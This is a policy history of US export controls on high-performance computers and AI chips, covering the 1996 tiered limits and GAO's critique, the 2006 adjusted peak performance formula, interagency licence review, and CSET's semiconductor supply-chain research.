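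Goodman and colleagues called the assumption overly optimistic except for the problems that are easiest to split up. In tests of one weather model, a cluster on an ordinary office network ran four times slower than a single-processor Cray from the late 1980s, and adding machines beyond the eighth helped little. Clusters did well at jobs such as ray tracing, where each computer can work alone for a long time, but badly at jobs where the computers had to keep exchanging data. The researchers therefore did not use cluster performance to set the floor.

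They also quoted a Cray report arguing that assembling and running a cluster would cost far more than buying a comparable Cray. Cray had a commercial interest in making this argument, but it was awkward for the company's export business, because it implied that workstations could not replace a Cray and so strengthened the case for controlling Cray's machines.

### The 1996 limits and GAO's objections

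President Clinton announced new limits in October 1995, and they took effect in January 1996. They sorted countries into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | None |
| 2 | South Korea, Brazil, Poland | Above 10,000 Mtops |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Israel | Above 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers; above 2,000 for military or weapons-related ones |
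| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Near-total ban |

Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese or Russian buyer was civilian. Commerce approved 395 licences for fast computers in fiscal 1995 but only 42 in fiscal 1997, while exports rose from about 300 machines to more than 3,300. China received 77 machines without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory got 17 machines illegally. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export laws and was fined $8.5 million.

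Senator Thad Cochran, who feared that such sales had damaged national security, asked GAO to examine the basis for the decision. In September 1998, GAO found that the researchers had no empirical evidence for their central claim, that computers below a certain speed were uncontrollable. They had listed sensible factors but set only vague cut-offs, such as 200 to several thousand machines. They had also assumed that some computers would reach countries of concern and that preventing this would cost more than anyone would tolerate, but they had not calculated the cost.

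The ceiling had a different problem, because the researchers had described only what the United States did with fast computers, when the government had asked them to assess what countries of concern could do with them. The two can be quite different, since an American laboratory with decades of nuclear test data may gain little from a faster machine that would help a country that has conducted only a few tests. The principal author told the auditors that the government did not systematically collect information on foreign uses, and the 1995 study had recommended that it start.

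GAO was harder on the officials who had used the study. They had made no threat analysis of their own, and a former Defense official explained that nobody had asked the department for one. Energy Department scientists had information about how high-speed computers could help foreign nuclear programmes, but the officials did not use it in their decision. Nobody could explain the limit of 2,000 Mtops for military buyers in tier 3. It was less than half the speed that the researchers considered controllable, so by their reasoning it was bound to fail.

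The auditors also found that buyers in tier 3 mostly could not get comparable machines elsewhere. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. Two of the three Japanese competitors reported no sales to tier 3 countries, and the third did not break its figures down by country. One German company had made several such sales. Japan and Germany had their own export controls. China and India had built computers that American officials believed to run at about 2,000 to 2,500 Mtops, and an Energy Department official said that Russia's had never exceeded 2,000.

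### How the departments answered

Commerce replied that the old policy was "a relic of the Cold War" and that foreign availability was an outdated idea in a global market. It argued that computers were not a "choke point" in military production, because many military tasks ran well enough on ordinary machines. When GAO asked for the research behind this, Commerce cited only evidence from the Stanford study. The auditors pointed out that the Defense Department's own list of militarily critical technologies included high-performance computing. They also quoted Commerce's statement, in its annual report that March, that setting limits above foreign availability was the key to effective controls.

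The Defense Department said the study was only one of many inputs and that it had "considered" the risks. GAO had reviewed all four sources that officials named and found that the study was the only one they cited consistently. The slides that the Defense Department showed Congress in October 1995 drew almost entirely on it. A Georgia Tech publication listing for *Building on the Basics* also describes it as much of the basis for the change that Clinton announced. GAO's argument seems stronger, since it asked for documents several times and did not get them. But the National Security Council also refused to show GAO the analysis used in the final decision, so better evidence may have existed.

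The researchers had already largely conceded the point about foreign uses, and they came closer to GAO's position on upgrades. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded that controls on hardware were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past." (Patrick Homer had replaced Burkhart.) They found it increasingly hard to name a use that met all three conditions. They also noted a proposal for officials to judge each computer by the highest speed it could reach after upgrades, rather than its speed when it left the factory. This would remove the worry that a buyer might secretly add processors. GAO took the proposal as a sign that some of the machines the government had considered uncontrollable could be controlled.

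### Who turned out to be right

When the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was called until 2002, released the 1998 study, it announced that the predictions from 1995 had "proved correct." It cited the prediction that computers faster than 2,000 Mtops would be widely available by 1997. That was an easy test, because the researchers had already considered such machines uncontrollable in 1995 and had forecast a floor of about 7,500 Mtops for 1997.

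GAO's figures allow a rough check on the harder forecast. American companies exported 3,967 fast computers between January 1996 and September 1997, and 329 of them ran faster than 7,000 Mtops. The manufacturers had said they lose track of machines once there are anywhere from 200 to several thousand of them, so 329 could be above or below that point. The figure also leaves out computers sold inside the United States, which smugglers could buy too. The auditors were right that the researchers had not defined "uncontrollable" well enough for anyone to test it.

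Some of GAO's other evidence supports the researchers' claim that nobody could keep track of machines sold through dealers, more than GAO admitted. The auditors compared the records that exporters had to keep on their customers and found that some companies had listed dealers as the final users. One company sold to foreign firms that resold the computers to buyers the company did not know. German officials said they did not enforce American rules on re-exporting unlicensed American computers. GAO's finding that foreign companies sold few fast computers to China or Russia did not answer the researchers' claim, which was about the resale of American computers.

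GAO also asked agencies for cases in which a country of concern had upgraded an American computer past the legal limit. The agencies had none, but they had few ways to detect such upgrades. American officials who visited exported computers checked that the machine was there but not how it was being used, and they had no computer-specific training. China did not allow these visits until the middle of 1998.

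Congress responded to the sales by reducing the discretion it had left to exporters. From early 1998, exporters had to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 Mtops to a tier 3 country, and the government had ten days to object. Commerce also had to inspect every such machine after delivery. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* found that the government had let most of 938 proposed exports go ahead without a licence, and that Commerce had completed inspections of 104 of the 390 computers shipped in fiscal 1998, or about 27 percent. All 104 inspections were favourable, but they could establish little beyond the computers' location.

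The President raised the limits again in July 1999, and this time the law required him to justify the change to Congress. GAO examined whether his report met the legal requirements and whether the facts supported it. It could not judge the new limits because they were based on two terms, "widely available" and "uncontrollable," that neither law nor regulation defined. GAO had made the same objection the year before. In *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the Bureau of Export Administration allowed exports without a licence up to 28,000 Mtops for tier 3 and 45,000 for tier 2, at least four times the highest limits of 1996.

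By 2006 Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts had places on the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers, and BIS cited them as a reason for setting its new limit where it did. These clusters are better evidence that the old limit had failed than the increase itself, which could have been a concession to industry. Goodman and colleagues had warned in 1995 that networked computers would keep causing trouble for the controls because they were hard to track and hard to rate with a single number such as CTP, and they were right about where the technology was going. GAO's finding that in 1996 the government did not know what it was giving up was also correct, and neither the later growth in computing nor the departments' replies changed that.

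### The 2006 formula

By 2004, nobody in government defended composite theoretical performance (CTP), the existing measure of computer speed. The Defense and Energy Departments assessed the fast computers they used and tested how well different designs performed, and their findings led to a new formula for measuring speed. In April 2005, the United States proposed a limit based on it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. The group agreed in December, and the Bureau of Industry and Security put the change into effect in April 2006.

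BIS explained that CTP overstated some machines' scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. Cheap processors had gained special circuits for sound and video, which do very large numbers of short, imprecise calculations, and CTP counted these. It also rated a collection of ordinary processors as equal to a vector supercomputer, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and is much better at some military problems.

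The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 binary digits long, the kind that scientific work needs. For a machine with *n* processors,

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

R is a processor's peak rate, the number of these operations it can do per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. BIS called the 0.3 a rough approximation, based on how the two types compared over a representative range of uses. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second, and the new limit was 0.75 WT.

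The Cray XT3, a supercomputer of the time, linked ordinary AMD Opteron processors through Cray's own connecting hardware. An Opteron running at 2.4 GHz could do two 64-bit operations per cycle, so

- its peak rate R was 2 × 2.4 billion = 4.8 billion operations per second
- its weighted rate was 0.3 × 4.8 billion = 1.44 billion, or 0.00144 WT
- a machine with 520 of them came to 0.749 WT and stayed within the limit, while one with 521 came to 0.750 (0.75024 before rounding) and exceeded it.

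The Cray X1 used vector processors that could each do 12.8 billion operations per second. At a weight of 0.9, each processor counted for 0.01152 weighted teraflops (WT), so a machine with 66 of them exceeded the limit. An exporter could sell a computer that did about 2.5 trillion operations per second on ordinary processors before reaching the limit, but only about 0.83 trillion on vector processors.

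APP also settled the argument about clusters by excluding most of them. Exporters do not add together the performance of processors that communicate only over a local network or through software. BIS had little choice, because a buyer can assemble such a cluster after every part has been exported legally. BIS had considered more exact measures that included memory or connection speed, but rejected them because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. It therefore accepted a cruder measure partly to depend less on information from companies.

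Wassenaar's members set a separate limit of 0.04 WT for the software and know-how used to develop computers, based on chipmakers' projections of what would be in production by the end of 2007. BIS gave the example of a 4 GHz Itanium, an Intel server chip with two processor cores, and rated it at 0.0384 WT. Under the formula, that rating requires 32 operations per cycle, but Itaniums of that generation did eight, which would give 0.0096 WT. BIS may have had a board with four chips in mind, but it did not say so. The projected speed was also too high, since the Itaniums Intel was selling at the end of 2007 ran at less than 2 GHz. Anyone with the formula could have questioned the rating, but only people inside the industry were well placed to question the speed.

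The industry committee's part in choosing the formula and the limit is unclear. In explaining the rule, BIS credited both to the Defense and Energy assessment and did not mention the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee. The committee may well have commented on the formula beforehand, since its job includes advising on changes that the United States negotiates abroad. If it did, BIS did not publish what the committee recommended or say whether anyone followed it. The committee's role in helping exporters apply the formula is clearer. On its web page *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, BIS offered a 32-page manual, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance*, which it had prepared "in conjunction with" the committee. This was useful work for engineers who know their own processors, and much less sensitive than choosing the limit.

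APP has lasted longer than CTP did, although regulators have had to keep raising the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised it again after a report to Congress in June 2016, and AMD (2026) still publishes APP figures for its server processors.

### How well the checks worked

University researchers, manufacturers and auditors each caught mistakes that the others had missed or had no reason to look for. The researchers could tell that the committee's 75 percent was too high because they understood which problems split up well and had read the test results. GAO's auditors probably could not have made that argument. But even without knowing how a vector processor works, they could notice that nobody had estimated the cost of enforcement, and that the study covered American uses when the government had asked about foreign ones.

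However, GAO did not report until 32 months after the 1996 limits took effect. By then, according to the researchers' forecast, the floor would have risen well above its starting level. GAO did not offer a better limit, but recommended that the Defense Department study the threat and that the agencies consider options such as judging computers by their highest possible speed. An official who had to set a limit in 1995 could not have waited for the audit but could have used the researchers' rough range.

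Both the researchers and the auditors relied on manufacturers for facts about the market. GAO interviewed staff at Digital, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Sun, but Silicon Graphics refused to meet it while a criminal investigation was under way. The companies were most convincing when what they said did not help them. For example, their foreign subsidiaries told GAO that they competed mainly with other American companies, which weakened the case that controls merely shifted sales to foreign competitors. Cray's and Silicon Graphics's confidence that they could locate their machines was similar evidence.

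The most important information for setting the ceiling was what a Chinese or Russian weapons designer would do with a faster computer. Manufacturers did not know, the researchers had no data on it, and GAO could only report that the information was missing. Government weapons scientists and intelligence analysts were best placed to answer. The Energy Department did not complete a study until June 1998, at the request of a House committee. It concluded that fast computers could help China's nuclear programme the most, especially if a treaty banned all nuclear tests.

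## Since 1995: engineers at the Defense and Energy Departments and the national laboratories

On December 5, 1995, a few weeks before the new computer limits took effect, President Clinton signed *Administration of Export Controls* (Executive Order 12981), which still sets the basic procedure for reviewing applications to export dual-use items. Commerce kept the power to issue licences, but the order gave Defense and Energy, which employ weapons scientists, the right to review any application. State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which later became part of State, received the same right.

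Clinton told Congress, in a message printed as *House Document 104-142* (1995), that the order would make licensing more efficient and transparent for exporters while protecting national security. *Export Control Reform*, a later memo by his economic adviser Laura Tyson, credits him with imposing deadlines while assuring every agency of a chance to review. The two aims conflict to some extent, since a reviewer who wants to examine a product more closely usually needs more time.

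### Ninety days

If the departments disagree at every stage, the order's deadlines add up to exactly 90 days.

| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the application and refer it | Commerce | 9 | 9 |
| Recommend approval or denial | Defense, Energy, State | 30 | 39 |
| First decision | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal | Any reviewing department | 5 | 58 |
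| Second decision | Advisory Committee on Export Policy (assistant secretaries) | 11 | 69 |
| Appeal | Any dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
| Third decision | Export Administration Review Board (heads of departments) | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the President | Any dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

A department that recommends denial has to give its reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. A department that makes no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. So if Defense or Energy has too few engineers to review an application in time, Commerce decides without that department's advice rather than delaying the licence.

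The chair of the Operating Committee, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, considers the recommendations and decides alone, without a vote. The two higher bodies decide by majority, and four departments now have votes, so Defense and Energy need the support of State or Commerce to win. A senior political appointee confirmed by the Senate must sign the first appeal, and an engineer with a sound technical objection has five days to persuade one to take it up. The head of the department must sign any later appeal.

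The review period pauses while the exporter answers questions, while officials check on a foreign buyer, and in a few other cases. The order also gives exporters no right to sue over a late decision. According to Transport Topics, licensing officers were told to stop all processing shortly after the Trump administration took office in 2025, and the halt lasted months.

### One application, step by step

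Suppose an American company needs a licence to sell 1,000 advanced AI chips to a data-centre company in the Gulf. The example follows the real licensing procedure.

By the ninth day, a BIS licensing officer has confirmed the export-control code and sent the application to the other departments through USXPORTS, a classified database that Defense runs. At Defense, the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) prepares the department's position. A DTSA licensing officer asks the military services and the Joint Staff for their views, according to one of the agency's vacancy notices on USAJOBS, the federal jobs site.

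A DTSA engineer reads the technical part. DTSA's *Defense Technology Security Reviews* lists what reviewers weigh, including whether the technical information is consistent and whether the product suits its stated use. The buyer has described a building with one megawatt of electricity. The chips need about 1.5 kilowatts each, including their share of the servers, network and cooling, or 1.5 megawatts in all. Either the description is wrong or some of the chips are going somewhere else. The engineer has ten days from the referral to ask for the missing information, and the clock then stops until the exporter replies. The exporter answers that the buyer is adding a second hall.

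A scientist at an Energy Department laboratory asks whether anyone connected with the buyer works on weapons, and what such a person could calculate on 1,000 of these chips. One future tenant of the data centre shares an address with an explosives research institute. BIS may have a background report on the tenant, but the scientist can't find one.

State recommends approval. Defense recommends approval if American officials may visit and count the chips. Energy recommends denial, so the case goes to the Operating Committee. Before the meeting, BIS circulates its background report, which shows that the tenant works with the institute. The departments agree to approve the sale if the buyer keeps that tenant from using the chips, and the chair adopts both conditions. BIS then issues the licence.

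The engineer and the scientist each contributed something that BIS might have missed. But neither could do much without information about the buyer, and both depended on BIS to put the agreed conditions into the licence. In 2025, GAO found problems with both the information about buyers and the inclusion of agreed conditions in licences.

### Defense's engineers

DTSA has combined its licensing officers and technical staff in one Export Control Directorate. Four of the directorate's five divisions review products, and the fifth deals with regulations and other agencies. The division for Semiconductors, Cyber, Land and Sea reviews chips. According to DTSA, it also covers AI, quantum computing, warships, naval mines, artillery, firearms, armour, machine tools, and chemical, biological and nuclear items. On DTSA's 2016 organisation chart, one of the six technical groups handled electronics,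 but none had semiconductors in its name, so chips have evidently become a higher priority since then.

DTSA does not publish how many engineers it employs, or how many of them specialise in chips. An undated biography of a former director on GlobalNET puts the staff at more than 190, including policy analysts, security specialists and licensing officers as well as engineers. DTSA processed 44,676 licences in 2019, including munitions licences that the State Department issues. If 190 people had worked only on licences, each would have handled about 235 that year, or nearly one every working day. Many cases are routine and need little engineering, but engineers have to fit the difficult ones in among the rest.

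In a recruitment notice on USAJOBS, the agency advertised for electronics, aerospace and general engineers and physical scientists at GS-14 and GS-15, the top two grades of the ordinary federal pay scale. The notice is undated but uses "Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025. Applicants needed a suitable degree or equivalent experience and had to be able to get a Top Secret clearance. GS-15 applicants also needed a year's experience of analysing advanced defence systems and technologies.

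The notice was open only to current federal employees, veterans and a few other groups, such as some military spouses. An Nvidia chip designer outside these groups could not have applied, and an eligible one might have struggled to show the required year of work on defence systems. DTSA may recruit chip designers in other ways, but this notice would mostly attract people who know what the armed forces do with electronics. They are useful for judging military use but are less likely to know how a commercial chip company might redesign a product to fit just under a limit.

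### Energy and its laboratories

The Energy Department's reviews go through the Office of Nonproliferation and Arms Control, part of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which also maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The office's legal task is to look for risks that an export will help someone build weapons of mass destruction. It sends technical questions to the department's laboratories.

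Until recently that task had little to do with chips. NNSA's *FY 2020 Impact Report* (2021) lists a year of export-control work that included seminars on 3D printing for chemical plants and missiles, and a course in Malaysia on reviewing dual-use licence applications. AI was one topic in a seminar on chemical and biological weapons, but the report lists no work on chips or the machines that make them.

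By July 2026 the office was setting up a Microelectronics Export Controls Lab, Kaley Walker writes in the NNSA newsletter *DNN Sentinel* (2026). The national laboratories will use it to look for chip technologies that matter to national security and pass their findings to the agencies that handle licences. The laboratories could study a product before anyone applies to export it, without a 30-day deadline. Walker gives no budget, staff numbers or opening date.

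The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* includes plans for about 10,000 technical reviews of export licence applications in fiscal 2027. That is roughly a quarter of the number of applications BIS processed in fiscal 2023, though some of the reviews may be of applications to other agencies. The department also wants more equipment and people at the laboratories for chip controls.

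The reviews come under a budget line called Securing the Industrial Supply Chain, for which the department requested $49.2 million, up from $48.6 million the year before. Even if all of that went to licence reviews, it would be less than $5,000 per review, and the line also funds work with foreign export-control systems and American reactor designers. The department does not give a separate figure for chips or say how many laboratories take part in licence reviews or how many of their engineers know about chips.

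### Weapons expertise and AI chips

The laboratories employ people who make chips. Sandia National Laboratories designs electronics for nuclear weapons, and Sandia Lab News' *Pioneering trusted microelectronics for national security* (2025) says these must be dependable. *Sandia's Microelectronics Commons Partnerships and Capabilities* describes a silicon factory, a second factory for other semiconductor materials, a packaging plant and about 100 microelectronics laboratories. Sandia makes dozens of radiation-resistant products there.

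An engineer who has run a chip factory like Sandia's knows how the machines work and which steps are hard. Much of that knowledge is useful for export controls on chipmaking equipment, but it is less useful for the newest commercial chips. Sandia's silicon wafers are 200 millimetres across, while factories for advanced AI chips use 300-millimetre wafers and make much finer features. Sandia also makes many specialised parts for government customers. Its engineers would have little reason to know how many good AI chips a Chinese factory could get from each wafer, or how quickly that number might rise.

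Experience with supercomputers carries over better, although weapons simulations and AI training use numbers of different precision. Weapons scientists mostly calculate with 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can build up in a long simulation. Training an AI model tolerates much more rounding and mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip can therefore be excellent for AI and mediocre for simulating a warhead. APP, the 2006 formula for computer speed, ignores 16-bit calculations, so a reviewer who relied on it would badly underrate such a chip.

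A competent engineer could learn this difference in an afternoon. Laboratory engineers also know from their own machines how thousands of processors exchange data and how much power and cooling the processors need, which is much of what a reviewer has to understand about an AI data centre.

The larger gap is that the Energy Department has traditionally looked for risks related to weapons of mass destruction. In the invented case, its scientist could show correctly that 1,000 chips would add nothing to anyone's nuclear programme, and the buyer could still use them to train an AI system for drones or surveillance. BIS therefore learns little about those other uses when the department doesn't object. Defense considers a wider range of military uses. But the weapons laboratories have years of evidence on nuclear simulation, and no department's engineers have comparable evidence on how much military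 advantage a given number of AI chips provides.

The laboratories are probably most useful to BIS for questions that experiment or calculation can settle, such as whether a buyer can undo a restriction built into a chip. FLIR's 2013 claim about its encrypted handshake raised such a question. They are less useful for predicting what chipmakers will sell in two years or what customers will do with it. BIS also asks the departments for help with the technical limits used in its controls. According to GAO, Defense, Energy and State are core members of BIS's Emerging Technology Steering Committee, which works on technical parameters for new controls.

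### What the departments gain

Neither department sells chips, so neither loses a sale when BIS refuses a licence. This makes their engineers a useful check on the exporters' advice, but it can also make them too cautious. If an exported chip ends up in a Chinese weapon, people will ask why Defense didn't object, but nobody at Defense has to answer for an order that went to a foreign competitor, so its engineers may ask for more conditions than a sale needs.

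Both departments have an interest in the chip industry as customers. The Energy Department's 2027 request includes $25 million for Dirac, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, and $3 million towards Tuolumne, another at Lawrence Livermore. The money comes from the same appropriation as the licence reviews. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* also lists $115 million to speed up nuclear security work through AI. A large customer has reason to favour exports, because it wants suppliers that can afford to develop better chips, but also to oppose them when chips are scarce, because it wants its own orders filled first.

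The laboratories also do research with the industry. Sandia is a core partner in the Microelectronics Commons, a Defense Department programme to reduce reliance on foreign chips. Sandia Lab News (2025) reported in June 2025 that Sandia had become the first national laboratory to join the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research partnership meant to help rebuild American chipmaking. An engineer who works with a company and then reviews its export application will know its products unusually well, but may not want to upset a partner.

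In *Microelectronics Overview* (2016), Reno Sanchez and Perry Molley list Sandia's "Big 3" principles for working with outsiders: don't compete with industry, give companies a fair chance, and have no organisational conflict of interest. The slides don't cover how Sandia checks for conflicts of interest or whether it applies that principle to export reviews.

NNSA has a more direct stake in nuclear exports. Its nonproliferation office says in the July 2026 newsletter that its work includes helping American reactor companies win foreign customers. The same office reviews licences for nuclear goods. It has no comparable role in selling AI chips.

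The laboratories must also follow export rules. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegation Regarding National Nuclear Security Administration Laboratories Not Following Export Control Regulations* (2025) examined a complaint about how the weapons laboratories publish their research and made two recommendations to correct the problems it identified. Laboratory scientists might reasonably prefer narrow controls on technical information, since broad ones make it harder to publish.

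Researchers could look for bias in the departments' advice by comparing their recommendations with each other and with what happened to the exports. But GAO does not report how often each department objects or how often the chair overrules it, and the 85 percent approval rate shows only how cases end.

### What BIS does with the advice

GAO's June 2025 audit is the best evidence on how the review works in practice. GAO interviewed officials at all four departments and found that reviewers often could not easily get the information they needed.

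BIS processes applications in its own unclassified system, which the other departments can only sometimes use, and sends them the applications through USXPORTS. It keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website. Only a few people at Defense and Energy can access that site, and adding more takes time. BIS doesn't upload the reports to USXPORTS, so Energy officials said they didn't always know a report existed and might not think to look for it.

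Some officials got around this by recommending denial, which sent the case to dispute resolution, where BIS had to share what it knew with everyone. They told GAO that this wasted time and staff. The practice must also make the records misleading, because some of the recommended denials (GAO does not say how many) were requests for a document and had nothing to do with the product.

BIS agreed that no single system held everything the reviewers needed. It suggested changing its own system so that documents would transfer to USXPORTS, and creating a classified portal for all reviewers. It had asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to begin modernising its computer systems, but said that improvements to USXPORTS were up to Defense. Defense replied that USXPORTS was supposed to be the official database for every agency and that BIS didn't use it that way. Both explanations can be true, but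 they leave nobody responsible for fixing the problem. Congress had called for "seamless access" to this information in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Second, Defense identified seven licences from which BIS had removed one or more conditions after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and other countries. BIS had not consulted Defense, whose officials found out only when they looked up the old licences as precedents for new applications.

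BIS disputed part of this, saying it had imposed conditions on two of the seven licences. It acknowledged removing conditions from the other five and cited a memo it had sent the departments in November 2014 to stop reviewers from adding unnecessary ones. It said the conditions removed from three of the five licences repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and those removed from the other two dealt with products or uses that were not part of the application.

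This explanation is plausible, because redundant conditions can confuse exporters and a condition on a product that nobody is shipping does nothing. But judging whether a condition is redundant can require technical knowledge. An exporter's assurance that a chip will run only medical software differs from a condition limiting which other computers the buyer can connect it to, even if the two look similar to a licensing officer. The people who wrote the conditions were in the best position to judge, and BIS didn't ask them. Officials at Defense said the memo was outdated and confusing, and that leaders of both agencies agreed it did not allow BIS to act alone.

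Seven licences are few compared with the tens of thousands that BIS handles each year, but Defense found them while looking for something else, so there may be more. GAO doesn't say what the products were, whether any were chips, or whether any buyers misused them.

BIS told GAO that it had agreed in 2023 to stop removing conditions that conflicted with the memo and to send such cases to dispute resolution. GAO doubted that this would be enough, because the seven cases had already been through dispute resolution when BIS changed them. It recommended that Commerce give the reviewers access to all relevant information, consult them before changing their conditions, and agree with them on new written guidance. Its fourth recommendation was about BIS's workforce planning.

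Commerce agreed with all four recommendations. In December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and GAO lists all four as open. Commerce may have changed some of its practices without telling GAO, but it has provided no evidence that it did. The laboratories' new work on microelectronics will not solve the problem, because even an engineer who fully understands a chip may not know that BIS has a file on the buyer.

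## Since 2018: think-tank researchers as a source of chip expertise

In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act. Section 1758 requires the President to run a regular process, with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not yet on any control list. Commerce must then control their export. In the act's policy statement, Congress called for the process to draw on expertise in government, industry and academia.

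BIS already had a smaller version of this power. According to *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, a client note from the law firm Akin Gump, BIS had been able since 2012 to control any unlisted item that gave the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, as long as the government worked to get its allies to adopt the same control within three years. Congress turned this option into a duty while also tightening the rules on foreign investment. A committee led by the Treasury reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and buyers must notify it of some deals involving technologies on Commerce's control lists. A technology missing from the lists could therefore leave the country through exports or through the sale of the company that invented it.

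### Public comments and a new committee

The act does not define "emerging" or "foundational", as the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg point out, and it treats the two categories the same. BIS asked the public what the words should mean. In November 2018 it asked about emerging technologies, listing 45 examples under 14 headings, including AI and biotechnology, and received 246 responses from companies, academics and others. It did not ask about foundational technologies until August 2020, when it gave no examples and received 54 comments.

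These figures come from Rafaelof (2021), *Unfinished Business*, a staff study for a commission that advises Congress on China. The study also covers the Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee, which BIS created by giving an older research committee a new task. BIS began recruiting in August 2018, and the Secretary of Commerce picked 19 members from industry and academia. They first met 21 months later, in May 2020, and had met twice more by June 2021. The law, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4817*, requires the committee to meet with the agencies at least every 120 days and at least half its members to have clearance for classified material. Once the committee started, it met at roughly the required pace. But Rafaelof found no conclusions or actions resulting from the meetings, and the BIS official entitled to commission a special report from the committee had not asked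 for one.

She concluded that Commerce had failed to carry out its responsibilities. The US-China Business Council's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, subtitled "A Null Set?", covered the subject from the perspective of companies that trade with China.

BIS's *Emerging Technology Division*, the web page of the unit that now does this work, lists 46 controls under section 1758 that the United States agreed with other countries. Of these, 28 cover marine toxins and chemicals that can be made into weapons. Seven concern semiconductors or how to make them, such as software for designing an advanced type of transistor, but none covers AI chips. BIS also imposed one control on its own, on software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images and similar data. BIS asked the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt this control, but they did not agree,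 and it expired in January 2023.

BIS has a partial defence. Congress told it to seek agreement with other countries, which is slow, and the satellite software shows what can happen when they refuse. BIS also told GAO that it had sent Congress ten reports on section 1758 and had built on existing ways of consulting industry and other agencies. But none of this explains why the committee took 21 months to meet, or why BIS spent years asking for definitions that the law did not require. The bigger problem may have been that BIS's question was too broad. A request for views on AI as a whole gets hundreds of general answers, whereas an official writing a control needs to know which machine or chip to restrict, who else makes it and how long a replacement would take. Researchers outside the government were already working on those questions.

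### CSET's map of the chip industry

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in January 2019 under Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. One of its researchers, Saif Khan, had two physics degrees and had worked as a patent and intellectual-property lawyer in the technology industry.

Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, divided chipmaking into its stages and inputs and asked which countries' companies led in each. They first estimated how much each segment contributes to the value of a finished chip. Fabrication, the work of turning a silicon wafer into chips, came to 38.4 percent, design to 29.8 percent and the machines used in chip factories to 14.9 percent. They then multiplied each segment's value by each country's market share and added up the results. For China:

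- fabrication: 38.4 × 7% = 2.7 points
- design: 29.8 × 5% = 1.5 points
- assembly, testing and packaging: 9.6 × 14% = 1.3 points
- everything else: about 0.5 points

This gives China 6 percent of the total. The United States had 39 percent, and its allies (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several European countries) had 53 percent.

A small share of the value can still give a country a lot of leverage. Design software made up only 1.5 percent of the value, but American companies had 96 percent of that market, and nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand. So Khan and colleagues also rated China's ability in dozens of narrower segments. They called an item a "chokepoint" if advanced chip production needs it and only the United States and its allies make it. The strongest chokepoints are expensive, hard to copy, dependent on know-how learned on the job, and made by very few companies.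 The best examples were the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on a wafer. Chokepoints are close to the "keystone" equipment in the Bucy report of 1976, but CSET named the machines and showed its sources.

Khan and colleagues had no stake in sales to China, but they depended on figures from people who did. Their market data came from company accounts, commercial research firms such as IC Insights and VLSI Research, and two trade associations, SIA and SEMI, whose members sell chips and chipmaking equipment. A company has little to gain by misstating its market share to a trade association, so this probably matters less than it would for a claim about how easily a customer could switch to a foreign supplier.

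The figures were also less precise than they looked in the table. Companies such as Intel design, fabricate and package their own chips and don't report separate revenue for each activity, so CSET had to estimate market shares for all three, which account for 78 percent of the total value. It assigned each company to the country of its headquarters, even though many American companies have large operations in China. When it compared factories, it counted a factory's entire capacity as advanced if the factory could make any advanced chips, and it included some capacity that was still only planned. Khan and colleagues disclosed all of this. The errors could easily move China's share by a percentage point or two, but they didn't affect the policy argument, which rested on the fact that no Chinese company could make the best lithography machines.

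### How the research reached the White House

The best-documented link between these studies and the chip rule that BIS issued on October 7, 2022 is the movement of researchers into government. The Wire China (2025) interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials and reported that several CSET researchers had joined the Biden administration by 2021, including Matheny, Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra. Chris McGuire joined them from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, where he had led research. Congress had set up the commission, which recommended export controls on China in a 2021 report.

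Chhabra ran the technology directorate at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates policy for the President, and several former officials described him as a key architect of the rule. According to the Carnegie Endowment's history of Biden's China policy (2026), Chhabra, McGuire and the NSC's economics staff led the search for chokepoints in the supply chain and the legal means to use them. Senior officials approved the directorate's strategy paper in the summer of 2021. A plan for the controls was ready by late 2021, but arguments between departments delayed it until October 2022.

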